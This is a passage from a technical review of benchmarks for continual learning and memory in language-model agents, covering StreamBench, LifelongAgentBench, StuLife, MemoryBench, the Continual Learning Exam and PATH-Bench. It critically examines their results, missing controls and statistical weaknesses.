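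StreamBench builds its sequences by shuffling seven existing datasets, which contain 9,702 items in total. The model writes SQL queries in Spider, CoSQL and BIRD, writes Python code in DS-1000, and calls online tools in ToolBench. In DDXPlus it chooses one of 49 diagnoses for a patient, and in HotpotQA it combines facts from several documents to answer a question. The SQL prompts include the database's tables and columns, so the model doesn't have to discover them, unlike in Asawa and colleagues' review database.

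The main experiments compared several ways of using past items. MemPrompt, an earlier method, stores every item with the model's answer and the feedback, then retrieves the most similar records for each new item. Self-StreamICL works similarly but stores only correct answers. In MAM-StreamICL, three models take turns answering and share one store of correct answers. Wu and colleagues also tested the models with no examples and with a fixed set of correct examples. The table gives accuracy in percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku. Each row is an average over the three models except the last, which comes from a single run shared by all three.

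| Method | Spider | CoSQL | BIRD | DS-1000 | ToolBench | DDXPlus | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 67.9 | 50.6 | 29.6 | 37.7 | 61.4 | 52.9 | 48.5 |
| Fixed examples | 68.6 | 50.6 | 30.4 | 33.3 | 68.6 | 61.0 | 53.1 |
| MemPrompt | 70.8 | 53.3 | 32.0 | 35.5 | 64.3 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| Self-StreamICL | 74.6 | 55.1 | 35.3 | 41.3 | 71.3 | 70.6 | 54.8 |
| MAM-StreamICL | 75.7 | 55.2 | 36.4 | 43.1 | 75.9 | 83.5 | 55.2 |

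When Wu and colleagues gave the models only records of wrong answers, accuracy sometimes fell below the score with no examples, even though the records labelled the answers as wrong. Records of right answers alone consistently raised accuracy. One likely reason is that the label "wrong" gives a model little information. A model told that its diagnosis was wrong still has 48 others to choose from, and it now has a bad example in its context.

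Part of the improvement came from having examples to imitate. The fixed examples account for nearly three quarters of Self-StreamICL's advantage over no examples on HotpotQA, and nearly half on the diagnosis task. On the SQL datasets they changed scores by less than one point, so almost all the improvement came from the model's own past answers. BIRD's 1,534 questions cover only 11 databases, so a similar past question will often concern the same tables.

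A model that stores only its own right answers as examples never collects one for a kind of item it always gets wrong. Sharing the store among three models helps. GPT-3.5 Turbo often missed chronic rhinosinusitis, a long-lasting inflammation of the sinuses, but Claude 3 Haiku could recognise it, and its right answers became examples for the other two models. Sharing raised diagnostic accuracy from 70.6% to 83.5%. It cost no more than the average for running one of the models, since only one of the three answers each item.

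Stronger models benefited too. With Self-StreamICL, GPT-4o's accuracy on diagnosis rose from 70.6% to 92.0%. On HotpotQA, however, GPT-4o scored 67.0% with its own past answers and 66.9% with fixed examples, so accumulating experience added almost nothing. Self-StreamICL also uses far more text. On the diagnosis task, it raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's usage from about 1,400 tokens per correct answer to about 6,700.

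### Replaying past successes

In LifelongAgentBench, released in May 2025, Zheng and colleagues tested agents that act over several steps. Their tasks come from three environments:

- **Databases:** 500 tasks in MySQL, a common database system, such as adding a payment record or listing vehicles by price. They draw on 22 SQL skills. Each task has a new table, and the agent gets the table's name and columns.
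- **Operating system:** 500 tasks on a Linux machine, such as creating users and setting file permissions. They draw on 29 Bash commands, the text commands that control the system, and each takes 9 to 12 commands.
- **Knowledge graph:** 396 questions about a network of linked entities, such as which semi-firm cheese is made from both sheep's and goat's milk. The agent answers in two to nine actions, for example by following a link or finding what two sets have in common.

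Zheng and colleagues dropped operating-system tasks with fewer than nine commands because replay had helped little with them in early tests. Their operating-system results therefore probably overstate how much replay helps on ordinary tasks.

They measure how closely two tasks are related by the skills they share. If a is the share of the first task's skills that the second also needs, and b is the share of the second task's skills that the first also needs, then their relatedness is the harmonic mean of the two:

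relatedness = 2ab / (a + b)

For example, one task is to delete equipment records that meet a condition, which takes two skills: deleting, and filtering by a single condition. Another is to list the available vehicles by price, which takes three: selecting, filtering by a single condition, and sorting by one column. The tasks share one skill, filtering, so a = 1/2, b = 1/3, and their relatedness is 0.4. Zheng and colleagues do not break down their scores by relatedness, so it remains an open question whether an agent gains more from replaying a related task than an unrelated one.

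In the experiments, the harness put up to 64 of the agent's most recent successes into the context. The run with no examples serves as a stateless control. These are the success rates on the database tasks, where a dash means that the hardware ran out of memory:

| Model | 0 examples | 1 | 4 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
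| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.74 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.74 | – |
| QwQ-32B | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.31 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.35 | – | – | – |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.18 | – | – | – |

Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, rose from 0.19 to 0.78. It gained 0.59 out of a possible 0.81, a normalized gain of 0.73. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B started at 0.82 and fell to 0.74 with 32 examples. Its high starting score cannot fully explain the fall, because Llama-3.1-70B started at almost the same level and rose to 0.90. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the models' architecture explains the difference, but they did not test this.

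Replay helped Llama-3.1-8B much less in the other environments. On operating-system tasks, its success rate rose from 0.43 to 0.50 with 4 or 16 examples, then fell to 0.42 with 32. On the knowledge graph, it rose from 0.28 to 0.35 with one example, then fell to 0.33 with four. With 16 or more, the examples were so long that the hardware ran out of memory.

### Were the weaker models learning the answer format?

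Llama-3.1-8B's score on database tasks rose surprisingly fast, from 0.19 to 0.73 with four examples, even though four tasks can cover only some of the 22 SQL skills. The model could not have been learning about a particular database, since every task uses a new table. Qwen2.5-7B, a model of similar size, scored 0.74 with no examples.

One possible explanation is that the smaller Llama model already knew enough SQL and was learning how to submit its answers. Every reply must name its action in a set phrase and put one SQL statement on a single line inside a marked code block. A reply that breaks this format fails the task immediately. In one failure that Zheng and colleagues describe, the agent wrote a suitable command to add a payment record but left out the code block. A replayed success shows the agent the required format.

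This explanation is an inference. The error analysis lists format violations among four common types of failure, but it gives examples without counts. Another result suggests that replay can teach more than format. With eight examples, success rose from 0.49 to 0.62 on hard database tasks but only from 0.70 to 0.75 on easy ones, although both use the same format. But those starting scores are far above Llama-3.1-8B's 0.19, so the result is weak evidence about that model. A run like Wu and colleagues', with a few fixed, correctly formatted examples, would help test the explanation.

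### Splitting the examples and voting

Long contexts take a lot of compute and can distract a model, so Zheng and colleagues proposed group self-consistency. This method splits the past successes into groups, has the model answer once for each group, and takes a vote among the answers. With 16 examples in 16 groups, the model answers 16 times, each time with one example in its context.

They report that this raised Llama-3.1-8B's success rate on databases from 0.61 to 0.75 with 16 examples. But in their main results, the same model reached 0.75 with 16 examples and no grouping. The two sets of results disagree at other points as well:

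| Llama-3.1-8B on databases | 0 examples | 1 | 4 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain replay, main results | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Plain replay, grouping experiment | 0.16 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| One example per group, with voting | – | – | 0.59 | 0.75 |

Zheng and colleagues do not explain the difference. They describe the same model, environment and way of choosing examples for both experiments, and they give one score per setting with no error margin. If the success rate can vary by 0.14 between two runs of plain replay, an improvement of 0.14 is weak evidence for grouping. Qwen2.5-32B's fall of 0.08 is uncertain for the same reason, although all four of its scores with replay are lower than its score without it.

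Results for Qwen2.5-7B were mixed. On databases, grouping raised its score with 16 examples from 0.72 to 0.77, but the model had scored 0.76 with no examples. The best evidence for grouping comes from the knowledge graph, where the model scored 0.22 without examples, 0.19 with 16 in one context, and 0.36 with 16 split into groups. Even there, the voting may have helped regardless of the examples. To test this, researchers would have to let a model answer 16 times without examples and vote.

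Grouping shortens each context. On databases, it cut Llama-3.1-8B's average input from 17,874 tokens to 2,888. The second figure must be for a single answer, since 16 records would not fit in 2,888 tokens. Sixteen answers then take about 46,000 tokens, more than twice as many as plain replay. Grouping therefore lets an agent use more examples on hardware with limited memory, but the agent has to process more tokens in total.

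### Attempts to measure forgetting

Zheng and colleagues present their benchmark as a way to study catastrophic forgetting, but their main measure is the success rate over the whole stream of tasks. Agents do not return to earlier tasks, so the results do not measure forgetting directly. The results also depend on the single task order used, and later researchers found that reordering the tasks changes the agents' rankings.

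*SWE-Bench-CL* (Joshi, Chowdhury and Uysal, 2025) contributed a dataset and a set of measures, but no finding about whether coding agents learn or forget. Its 273 tasks are real bug reports and feature requests from eight open-source Python projects, arranged by date and difficulty. Joshi and colleagues planned to measure forgetting by retesting agents on every earlier task after each new one. This would take about 5,400 test runs, and they had not completed it when they published. They did try small models such as Gemma-3-12B, along with Gemini 2.0 Flash, using the testing software from an older benchmark, but the software did not fit the new tasks and often failed. Pass rates were generally below 8.5%, and agents with memory did no better than those without, or slightly worse. Joshi and colleagues call these results inconclusive and suggest that the memories contained mostly failed attempts.

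### A simulated university term

StuLife, a benchmark from August 2025, takes an agent through a term at an imaginary university. Cai, Hao and colleagues wrote 1,284 tasks for it with the help of DeepSeek-R1 (*Building Self-Evolving Agents via Experience-Driven Lifelong Learning*, 2025). The agent studies the student handbook, chooses courses, contacts advisors, books library seats and joins clubs. It also attends classes and takes midterm and final exams in eight courses. Earlier choices can affect later tasks. The agent is told the current time but isn't reminded to go to class, so it has to check its schedule and go to the right room.

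The main score, StuGPA, is out of 100, with 50 points for exams, 30 for class attendance and 20 for other campus activities. The activities score includes penalties for irresponsible behaviour, such as booking a library seat and not using it. GPT-5 scored highest among the models, with 17.90, followed by Grok 4 with 17.38 and a version of DeepSeek-V3.1 with 17.04. A group of university students averaged 85.24.

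Much of this gap comes from the test's default rules. The harness clears the agent's context before every task, so the agent keeps only what it saves with tools such as a calendar or a draft folder, while the students could remember their classes. GPT-5's score therefore measures how well it performs with almost no persistent state, and is weak evidence of how well it would learn with a memory system.

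The low scores also reflect a lack of initiative. GPT-5 succeeded in only 4.68% of the tasks that it had to start on its own according to a schedule, compared with 88.13% for the students. Cai and colleagues found that agents often did nothing when told it was 8:00, even if they had an event then, because they never checked the schedule. A separate measure, the long-term retention rate, covers tasks that depend on information from earlier in the term. The best model, Grok 4, reached 10.65%. This measure cannot distinguish agents that never saved the information from agents that saved it and later lost it, since both fail the tasks.

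Cai and colleagues then added memory systems to Qwen3-235B, which had scored 16.03 under the default rules. A simple retrieval system that inserted raw records of past tasks lowered the score to 10.98, while MemGPT, which organises and manages what it stores, raised it to 19.99. Combining memory with instructions on planning and specific skills gave 21.07, the best result in the study.

With MemGPT, the agent's score rose by 4.0 points, but about 3.4 of those points came from 11 more correct exam answers. Exam accuracy rose from 16.88% to 23.75%, or from 27 correct answers to 38 out of 160, and a difference of that size could easily arise by chance. Updating the model's weights also had a modest effect. When Cai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on its own successful attempts, its score rose from 13.31 to 15.43, but its exam accuracy did not change.

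### Memory systems against plain retrieval

Simple retrieval did better in *MemoryBench* (Ai, Tang and colleagues, 2025) than in StuLife. The benchmark uses 11 datasets of legal, academic and general tasks, and a language model plays the user and comments on each answer. The systems could store the comments from training tasks before they faced new ones. With Qwen3-8B, none of three specialised memory systems (A-Mem, Mem0 and MemoryOS) consistently beat plain retrieval from the stored conversations. On tasks with short inputs and long outputs, the model did best with no memory. The specialised systems did beat plain keyword search on LoCoMo, the kind of conversation test that their designers had used. Ai and colleagues argue that Mem0 and MemoryOS treat all input as facts to recall, whereas a user's comment is a lesson about how to do a task. The format of the records may explain the difference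 from StuLife, since the MemoryBench harness retrieved feedback conversations or single messages instead of long records of an agent's actions. The specialised systems were also slow. MemoryOS usually needed more than 17 seconds per case to build its memory, and Mem0 could not process the longest inputs in a reasonable time.

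## What does progress through linked work assignments show?

Except in StuLife, tasks in the benchmarks of 2024 and 2025 rarely built on one another. *Continual Learning Exam*, released in October 2026, gives agents linked assignments of professional work. More than 50 industry experts wrote 120 sequences of five levels each, called ladders, based on their own jobs. The 600 levels cover 89 roles in fields such as finance, engineering, law and healthcare. They come with 23,981 real files and 19 simulated applications. The writers designed later levels to draw on five kinds of knowledge from earlier ones:

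- **Tools and skills:** how to use a program or carry out a procedure
- **Data:** earlier findings and files that a later assignment needs as input
- **Strategy:** approaches that worked and mistakes to avoid
- **User context:** the preferences of the people the agent works for
- **Domain knowledge:** the rules and conventions of the profession

### A chip-maintenance ladder

In one ladder, the agent works as a verification engineer for a company whose chip contains an old version of Ibex, an open-source processor core. Ibex's developers have since fixed bugs and security flaws, and the company needs to know which fixes matter to it.

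| Level | Assignment | What it takes from earlier levels | Checklist items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compare the old core with the latest version and list the fixes that affect the chip | – | 25 |
| 2 | Find out whether the core's count of completed instructions can be trusted | The list of fixes | 26 |
| 3 | Adapt the fixes to the old core and test them | The finding that one fix needs a signal the old core lacks; the test cases from level 2 | 28 |
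| 4 | Show which security fixes matter on the company's own core | The list of fixes; the patches from level 3 | 32 |
| 5 | Write fault notices for customers who bought two earlier chips | The tests from levels 2 and 4 | 36 |

An agent that remembers the missing signal can start adapting that fix as soon as it reaches level 3. But it still has to recheck its list against a new prototype at level 4 and rerun its tests at level 5 on an even older core, where the results may differ.

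Files and application records stay in place throughout a ladder, so an agent with an empty memory could still open a list it made at level 1. In 88 of the 120 ladders, an assignment or its checklist refers to a file from an earlier level. An agent may therefore succeed at a later level by finding the right file, without having learned anything.

### Grading and gating

Each level has a checklist, hidden from the agent, that averages 27 items. A submission must satisfy every item to pass, and the agent must pass each level to unlock the next. If it fails, the remaining levels in that ladder also count as failed, and the agent moves on to the next ladder.

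A separate agent running on DeepSeek V4 Flash grades the work by comparing the submitted files and application records with outcomes that the ladder's writer specified in advance. Its judgements matched human labels on 96.86% of 732 checklist items from 60 submissions.

The paper does not report agreement on whole submissions, where a single wrong mark can turn a pass into a fail. If the grader wrongly failed 3.14% of satisfied items, each independently, a flawless submission with 19 items, the average at level 1, would pass about 55% of the time. The best agent passed 79% of first levels with a single submission, so errors on satisfied items must be rarer than 3.14% or concentrated in a few submissions. Repeated gradings agreed on 553 of 556 items, so most errors probably recur every time, and grading a submission twice would not remove them.

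### How the 17 configurations performed

Zhao and colleagues tested 11 models in four harnesses, for a total of 17 configurations. In each of two trials, every configuration worked through all 120 ladders in the same order and kept its stored state from one ladder to the next. In the first trial, the agent had one submission per level. In the second, if a submission failed, the agent received feedback naming the category of the problem and could revise its work and submit once more.

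These are the results for Claude Code and Codex, with the share of all 600 levels passed in percent:

| Harness and model | One submission | Feedback and one revision | Full ladders, with revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 5 | 42.2 | 47.7 | 28 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 5 | 27.0 | 40.2 | 23 |
| Codex, GPT-5.6-Sol | 27.8 | 33.2 | 21 |
| Codex, GPT-5.6-Terra | 27.8 | 33.2 | 15 |
| Codex, GPT-5.6-Luna | 20.3 | 25.3 | 10 |

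The other six models each ran in two harnesses. OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that runs continuously and communicates through services such as WhatsApp. Hermes Agent, a similar program, followed in February 2026, according to *Hermes Agent Challenges OpenClaw*. The figures are again percentages of levels passed:

| Model | Hermes, one submission | Hermes, with revision | OpenClaw, one submission | OpenClaw, with revision |
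|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 25.3 | 33.7 | 18.7 | 24.0 |
| Doubao-Seed-Evolving | 20.3 | 30.0 | 14.5 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 25.7 | 26.7 | 18.2 | 19.8 |
| Hy3 | 20.3 | 27.3 | 9.8 | 14.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.8 | 27.3 | 11.3 | 10.0 |
| GLM 5.3 | 22.5 | 24.0 | 6.2 | 11.5 |

Sixteen of the 17 configurations scored higher in the second trial, with a median gain of 5.3 percentage points across all 17. DeepSeek V4 Pro in OpenClaw scored lower, although a second submission can only help on any given level. The drop may be due to chance, or to something unhelpful it stored from the feedback. Each configuration ran once per trial, so the scores have no error margins.

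Hermes beat OpenClaw with every model in both trials, by an average of 11.4 points with revision. This doesn't show that Hermes is better at learning, because it also led on first levels, which don't depend on other levels in the same ladder. With revision, Hermes passed 63% of first levels on average, and OpenClaw passed 45%. Hermes could have stored useful lessons from previous ladders, but it may also simply be better at carrying out assignments. It used 1.9 times as many tokens as OpenClaw, partly because it reached more levels.

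### Pass rates among the ladders that remain

With revision, Opus 5 passed level 1 in 86% of ladders but reached the end of only 23%. Dividing the number of ladders that passed each level by the number that reached it gives a different picture:

| Level | Ladders that reached it | Ladders that passed it | Pass rate among those reached | Same rate with one submission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 103 | 86% | 79% |
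| 2 | 103 | 68 | 66% | 62% |
| 3 | 68 | 47 | 69% | 76% |
| 4 | 47 | 40 | 85% | 67% |
| 5 | 40 | 28 | 70% | 80% |

An agent must pass each level to reach the next, so the fall from 86% to 23% is not evidence of forgetting. An agent that always had a 70% chance of passing the next level, without learning or forgetting anything, would pass level 1 in 70% of ladders, level 2 in 49% and level 5 in 17%. This gating also turns small differences in pass rate between runs into larger differences in score. If the pass rate were the same at every level, Opus 5's scores of 42.2% and 47.7% would imply rates of about 72.5% and 76.3% per level.

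The conditional rates avoid this multiplication, but each level's rate covers a different set of ladders. Suppose that half the ladders are easy, with a 90% chance of passing each level, and half are hard, with a 40% chance. The average pass rate is 65% at level 1. Most of the hard ladders soon drop out, so the rate among the remaining ladders rises to 75% at level 2 and 88% at level 5, without any learning. In the actual results, the median conditional rate with revision across the 17 configurations rises similarly, from 55% at level 2 to 80% at level 5.

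Later levels also have more requirements. The average checklist grows from 19 items at level 1 to 37 at level 5, and the instructions nearly double in length. An agent with an independent 98% chance of satisfying each item would pass a 19-item checklist 68% of the time and a 37-item one 47% of the time. To keep the same pass rate on the longer checklist, it would have to halve its error rate per item. The conditional rate could therefore stay flat despite considerable learning, just as it could rise without any.

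The conditional rates at later levels are also based on few ladders. Opus 5's rate rose from level 4 to level 5 in one trial and fell in the other. In OpenClaw, Qwen3.8-Max passed level 4 in only 2 of the 13 ladders that reached it, then passed level 5 in both, so its conditional rate at level 5 was 100%.

### The missing control

No configuration ran with its stored state cleared between ladders, so the Exam lacks the kind of stateless control that Asawa and colleagues use to calculate gain. Its results show how well agents complete long sequences of work while they can store experience, but not how much the stored experience helped.

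Comparing the two trials can't settle that question either, because the second trial adds both another attempt and a diagnosis of what went wrong, which agents can save for later ladders. A run with two submissions and no diagnosis would show how much of the difference comes from trying again.

In *Where is Physical RSI capability from?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) separated such effects on six robot tasks for GPT-6 Astra, a newer model than any in the Exam. The agent attempted each task in two separate series of six rounds, with the objects in new positions each round. In the last three rounds, it succeeded in 15 of 36 attempts when it kept its files, records and feedback, 5 without the grader's feedback, and 3 when it kept nothing. Repeated attempts alone therefore achieved little, and most of the benefit depended on feedback. Because each series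 repeated the same task, the result provides little evidence about learning from one assignment to another.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge the gap in the Exam and describe a control run that would use the same model, tasks, feedback policy and budgets but reset the harness to its initial knowledge before each ladder. Comparing it with a run without resets would show the value of knowledge carried from ladder to ladder, such as how to use the simulated applications. It would not isolate the value of what the agent carries from one level to the next, because the agent would keep its memories within a ladder in both runs.

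That would take a reset before every level. If the levels stayed gated, the two runs would soon reach different levels, and their scores would again cover different sets of ladders. The Exam already allows a run to start at any level, with the necessary earlier files supplied. Researchers could therefore put every agent through all 600 levels regardless of failures, once with its memory intact and once with its memory cleared before each level, using the same supplied files both times. Differences in difficulty would then cancel out, and no ladder would drop out. In the first trial, Opus 5 attempted 349 levels for $411, or about $1.18 each. At that rate the two runs would cost about $1,400 in total, and probably more because later levels are longer.

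### What a matched comparison found elsewhere

Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, ran such a comparison on machine-learning research. Their five agents included two of the Exam's configurations, Claude Code with Opus 5 and Codex with GPT-5.6-Sol. The agents worked through streams of three to five related problems, such as forecasting traffic on different road networks, usually with 30 minutes per problem. One version kept its session and files between problems, and the other started afresh each time.

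Each agent received a score for its final solution and another for how quickly it found good ones. The speed measure averages the score of the agent's best solution so far across the 30 minutes. An agent that finds a solution worth 0.8 after 10 minutes gets 0.8 × 20/30 = 0.53, and one that finds it after 5 minutes gets 0.67, even though both finish with equally good solutions.

On this measure, all five agents did better when they kept their state. Opus 5 gained 7.5 points out of 100 and GPT-5.6-Sol gained 6.1. The final solutions of these two agents changed by −0.9 and −0.8 points, too little to distinguish from chance. Averaged over the five agents, keeping state improved the best solution so far by 24.0 points after a quarter of the time and by 1.2 points at the end. Only Sonnet 4.6, an older model, had a substantially better final solution, by 7.6 points.

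The Exam gives no credit for speed, so a comparison with a control might likewise show little difference in levels passed but a clearer difference in time or tokens. However, its later levels depend on specific findings from earlier ones, which could make memory more useful there than in these research problems.

In another experiment, Qin and colleagues cleared the session before each problem and passed on only written notes, either from earlier problems in the same stream or from an unrelated stream. For Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, unrelated notes improved the final solution about as much as relevant notes did, compared with having no notes. Better results with memory than without it therefore don't prove that an agent has learned anything specific to the task. In the Exam, a third run with notes from unrelated ladders would help separate the effect of general working habits from that of knowledge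 of the assignment.

An average effect near zero can also hide help and harm that cancel out. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) compared individual runs of AI research agents with memory kept or erased. On a graphics task, GPT-5.5 found that one approach gave little improvement, then returned to it after its memory was erased. On another task, a GLM model that kept its memory continued to refine its earlier idea, while the version without memory tried a bolder variant and did clearly better.

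## Does the order of past tasks change what an agent learns?

In a preliminary experiment for PATH-Bench, an August 2026 benchmark, Yang and colleagues gave four agents the same 50 LifelongAgentBench tasks in two different orders. CLIN, which keeps a text memory of causes and effects, had the highest average score in one order and the lowest in the other. Agent Workflow Memory (AWM), which writes down reusable procedures from successful attempts, moved from second to first. CLIN also fell from first to third in forward transfer. Yang and colleagues report only the ranks, so the agents' scores may have been close enough for chance to change the rankings.

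Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) give better evidence in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, with scores from repeated runs. They tested GPT-5-mini on the 812 web-browsing tasks of WebArena with one of two memory systems, AWM or ReasoningBank. ReasoningBank stores general lessons from successes and failures and retrieves the most relevant ones. Each agent went through the tasks three times in the default order and three times in each of two shuffled orders. The table gives average success rates in percent. Without memory, the model scored 54.8.

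| Order of tasks | AWM | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 54.1 | 56.3 |
| First shuffle | 49.1 | 49.8 |
| Second shuffle | 49.8 | 50.7 |

ReasoningBank appears to raise scores by 1.5 points in the default order and lower them by about 4.5 points in the shuffled orders. The gain could be chance (p = 0.23), but the losses are much larger. The default order tends to start with easy tasks, probably because the people who wrote the benchmark wrote those first.

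Order made little difference on VisualWebArena, a similar benchmark that also requires agents to interpret images. ReasoningBank scored 55.6 there in the default order and 56.0 and 56.4 in the shuffled ones. The WebArena comparison uses one no-memory score for all three orders. That is fair if every website is reset before each task, but some WebArena tasks edit the sites, and leftover edits could make a shuffled stream harder for any agent.

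### How an early memory spreads

Ye and colleagues read some of the agents' memories to find out what had gone wrong. In the map tasks, the website sometimes failed to load, and the agent fell back on the haversine formula, which gives the shortest distance between two points on a sphere and ignores roads. The estimate was occasionally close enough to pass, so the agent recorded the formula as a useful strategy. The earlier this memory appeared in a run, the more often the agent retrieved it afterwards.

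Chance events can spread in the same way. On WebArena's GitLab tasks, the best and worst of three runs differed by 4.4 points without memory and by 7.8 with ReasoningBank. Memory increased the variation between runs in 17 of the 24 comparisons that Ye and colleagues made.

Starting with easy tasks may fill the memory store with sound procedures before harder tasks add doubtful ones. Ye and colleagues did not test this directly, for instance by running the tasks from hard to easy. They did give the model more information when it wrote its memories, including the grading criteria, any failed clicks, and a warning against methods that the browser does not support. This raised ReasoningBank's score from 49.8 to 52.7 in the first shuffle and by 1.1 points in the second, still below the score without memory.

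Order could also matter through retrieval. Hu, Long and Wang (2026) argue that old and new experiences compete for limited space in the context, so later records may displace a helpful early one.

### How PATH-Bench builds a history

Shuffling tasks at random can show that order matters, but not which earlier tasks help or hinder a given task. Yang and colleagues tried to control these effects. They chose 120 Python tasks from BigCodeBench, each requiring a single answer, and 120 scenarios from WildToolBench, in which the agent uses tools to carry out four consecutive requests from a user. They excluded tasks that strong models already solved reliably.

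They then estimated how each task affects every other. For tasks i and j, they put i into a model's context as an example and measured the change in its score on j:

M(i, j) = score on j with i as an example − score on j with no example

Yang and colleagues ran three models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and GLM-5.0) on all 14,280 ordered pairs in a domain, with five runs per pair. For each model, they classed i as helpful, neutral or harmful to j based only on whether the average change was above, at or below zero. They labeled each pair with the result that at least two models shared, and did not use the pair if all three differed.

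Single labels are unreliable. If a model solves a task half the time, an example with no effect would still change its score over five runs about 75% of the time, and so be voted helpful or harmful. At least two of the three models agreed on 86% of the coding pairs, but they would agree on 78% if they voted at random with each answer equally likely. Each model matched the majority on 75% to 77% of the labelled coding pairs, compared with 71% for random votes.

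The labels are more informative when several examples are used together. When Yang and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash 3 to 12 examples labelled helpful for a coding task, its score rose by 8.8 to 13.7 points. Examples labelled harmful lowered it by 9.9 to 15.9 points, and random examples made little difference. This check covered only code, and the model had every example in its context, whereas an agent has only what its memory system stored and retrieved.

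Yang and colleagues used these labels to choose tasks for the sequences in which an agent repeatedly returns to one probe task. The five warm-up tasks are all labeled "helpful". The agent then does 100 more tasks, with the probe after every 6 to 12 of them. In a mostly helpful history, 70% of the 100 tasks are labeled "helpful" for that probe, and in a mostly harmful one, 70% are labeled "harmful". There were 50 sequences of each kind in each domain, and every agent did each sequence five times.

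### Eight agents on code and tool use

All eight agents ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Without memory, the model averaged 70.18% on code with mostly helpful histories and 67.67% with mostly harmful ones. On tool use, it averaged 42.80% and 43.00%. The table shows how many percentage points each agent's average was above or below these scores.

| Agent | What it stores | Code, helpful | Code, harmful | Tools, helpful | Tools, harmful |
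|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-M3 RAG | Records of past tasks | −0.2 | −0.3 | +2.7 | +2.3 |
| HippoRAG-v2 | Records linked in a graph | +0.3 | +0.2 | −1.1 | −1.3 |
| CLIN | Rules about causes and effects | −1.3 | −0.6 | +3.5 | +3.4 |
| AWM | Workflows | −4.6 | −5.7 | +0.1 | −0.2 |
| SimpleMem | Compressed interactions | −1.2 | −1.2 | +3.4 | +3.2 |
| MemRL | Records weighted by usefulness | +0.8 | +1.2 | +1.6 | +1.8 |
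| AutoSkill | Skills | +3.8 | +3.3 | −0.4 | −0.3 |
| SkillClaw | Skills | +0.6 | +1.8 | −1.7 | −2.2 |

AutoSkill scored highest on code, at 73.93% after mostly helpful histories, but slightly below the model without memory on tool use, at 42.38%. CLIN and SimpleMem showed the reverse. Yang and colleagues conclude that concrete experience suits single-answer coding tasks and condensed rules suit longer tool-use tasks. BGE-M3 RAG, the simplest agent, does not fit this explanation because it stores raw records but improved only on tool use.

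Whether a history was helpful or harmful made little difference to these averages, changing each agent's advantage or disadvantage by at most 1.2 points. This is not very surprising, because the labels describe only how a task affects the probe. Most of the average comes from the other 100 tasks, which Yang and colleagues did not choose to help or hinder one another.

### Gains that did not last

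The effects on probe scores are much larger. Yang and colleagues do not list the gain right after the warm-up, but it equals forward transfer minus backward transfer plus forgetting. The table compares this initial gain with the average gain on later probes for four of the agents on code. Both gains are in percentage points relative to the first attempt.

| Agent | Helpful history: initial | Helpful history: later | Harmful history: initial | Harmful history: later |
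|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-M3 RAG | 6.0 | 0.7 | 20.0 | 5.1 |
| HippoRAG-v2 | −0.4 | 4.6 | 17.2 | 7.0 |
| CLIN | 5.6 | 3.2 | 16.8 | 7.0 |
| AutoSkill | 6.8 | 6.7 | 7.2 | 6.7 |

In mostly harmful histories, BGE-M3 RAG gained the most from the warm-up but then lost three quarters of that gain. AutoSkill gained much less but kept nearly all of it, and ended with the better score. Yang and colleagues suggest that AutoSkill and MemRL forgot less than the two retrieval agents because they select among their memories before putting any into the context.

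The two kinds of history are also hard to compare because their initial gains differ. Both begin with five helpful tasks, so the gains should be similar, yet HippoRAG-v2 gained nothing in one and 17 points in the other. The two conditions probably use different probes. Each probe has only 119 other tasks to draw on, so it cannot have 70 that help it and 70 that hinder it, and no probe could serve in both conditions unless tasks repeat within a sequence. Agents therefore forgot more in harmful histories partly because they had gained more at first. BGE-M3 RAG kept a larger share of its initial gain in harmful histories, 25% against 12%.

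On tool use, labeling a history helpful or harmful predicted little about its effect on probe scores. Scores stayed within about five points of their level after the warm-up, and CLIN, AWM and SimpleMem mostly did at least as well with harmful histories as with helpful ones. In helpful histories, MemRL averaged higher than the model without memory, but its later probe scores were 3.4 points below its first.

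A smaller experiment on code comes closer to testing order. Each agent attempted the same probe before, between and after two blocks of five tasks. Each block was entirely helpful or entirely harmful, and all four combinations used the same probes. A helpful first block raised the next probe score for all eight agents. After a harmful first block, four agents still improved and four got worse, including BGE-M3 RAG, which fell by 14.7 points. Seven of the eight recovered when a helpful block followed a harmful one, and five lost some of their gain when a harmful block followed a helpful one.

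Yang and colleagues conclude that recent experience matters more than the accumulated total. To fully isolate the effect of order, they would have to run the same ten tasks with the blocks swapped and compare the final scores.

### Filtering memories before use

Yang and colleagues also built a filter, Selective Experience Use, that sits between an agent's retrieval system and its model. Before each task, a language model compares the retrieved memories with the task and does one of three things:

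- It passes them on unchanged if they are relevant, concise and free of conflicts.
- It replaces them with a short summary if only part of the content is useful.
- It withholds them if they have no clear use or could mislead the agent.

The filter leaves the store itself alone, so a memory withheld from one task remains available for the next.

They tested it with HippoRAG-v2, AWM and AutoSkill on 20 of the 50 sequences in each condition. Measured forgetting fell in all 12 comparisons, by as much as 16.8 points on code and by 0.5 to 3.8 points on tool use. Forward transfer improved in 10 of the 12. The average score rose in 8, but AutoSkill, the best agent on code, lost 2.2 points with helpful histories and 3.3 with harmful ones.

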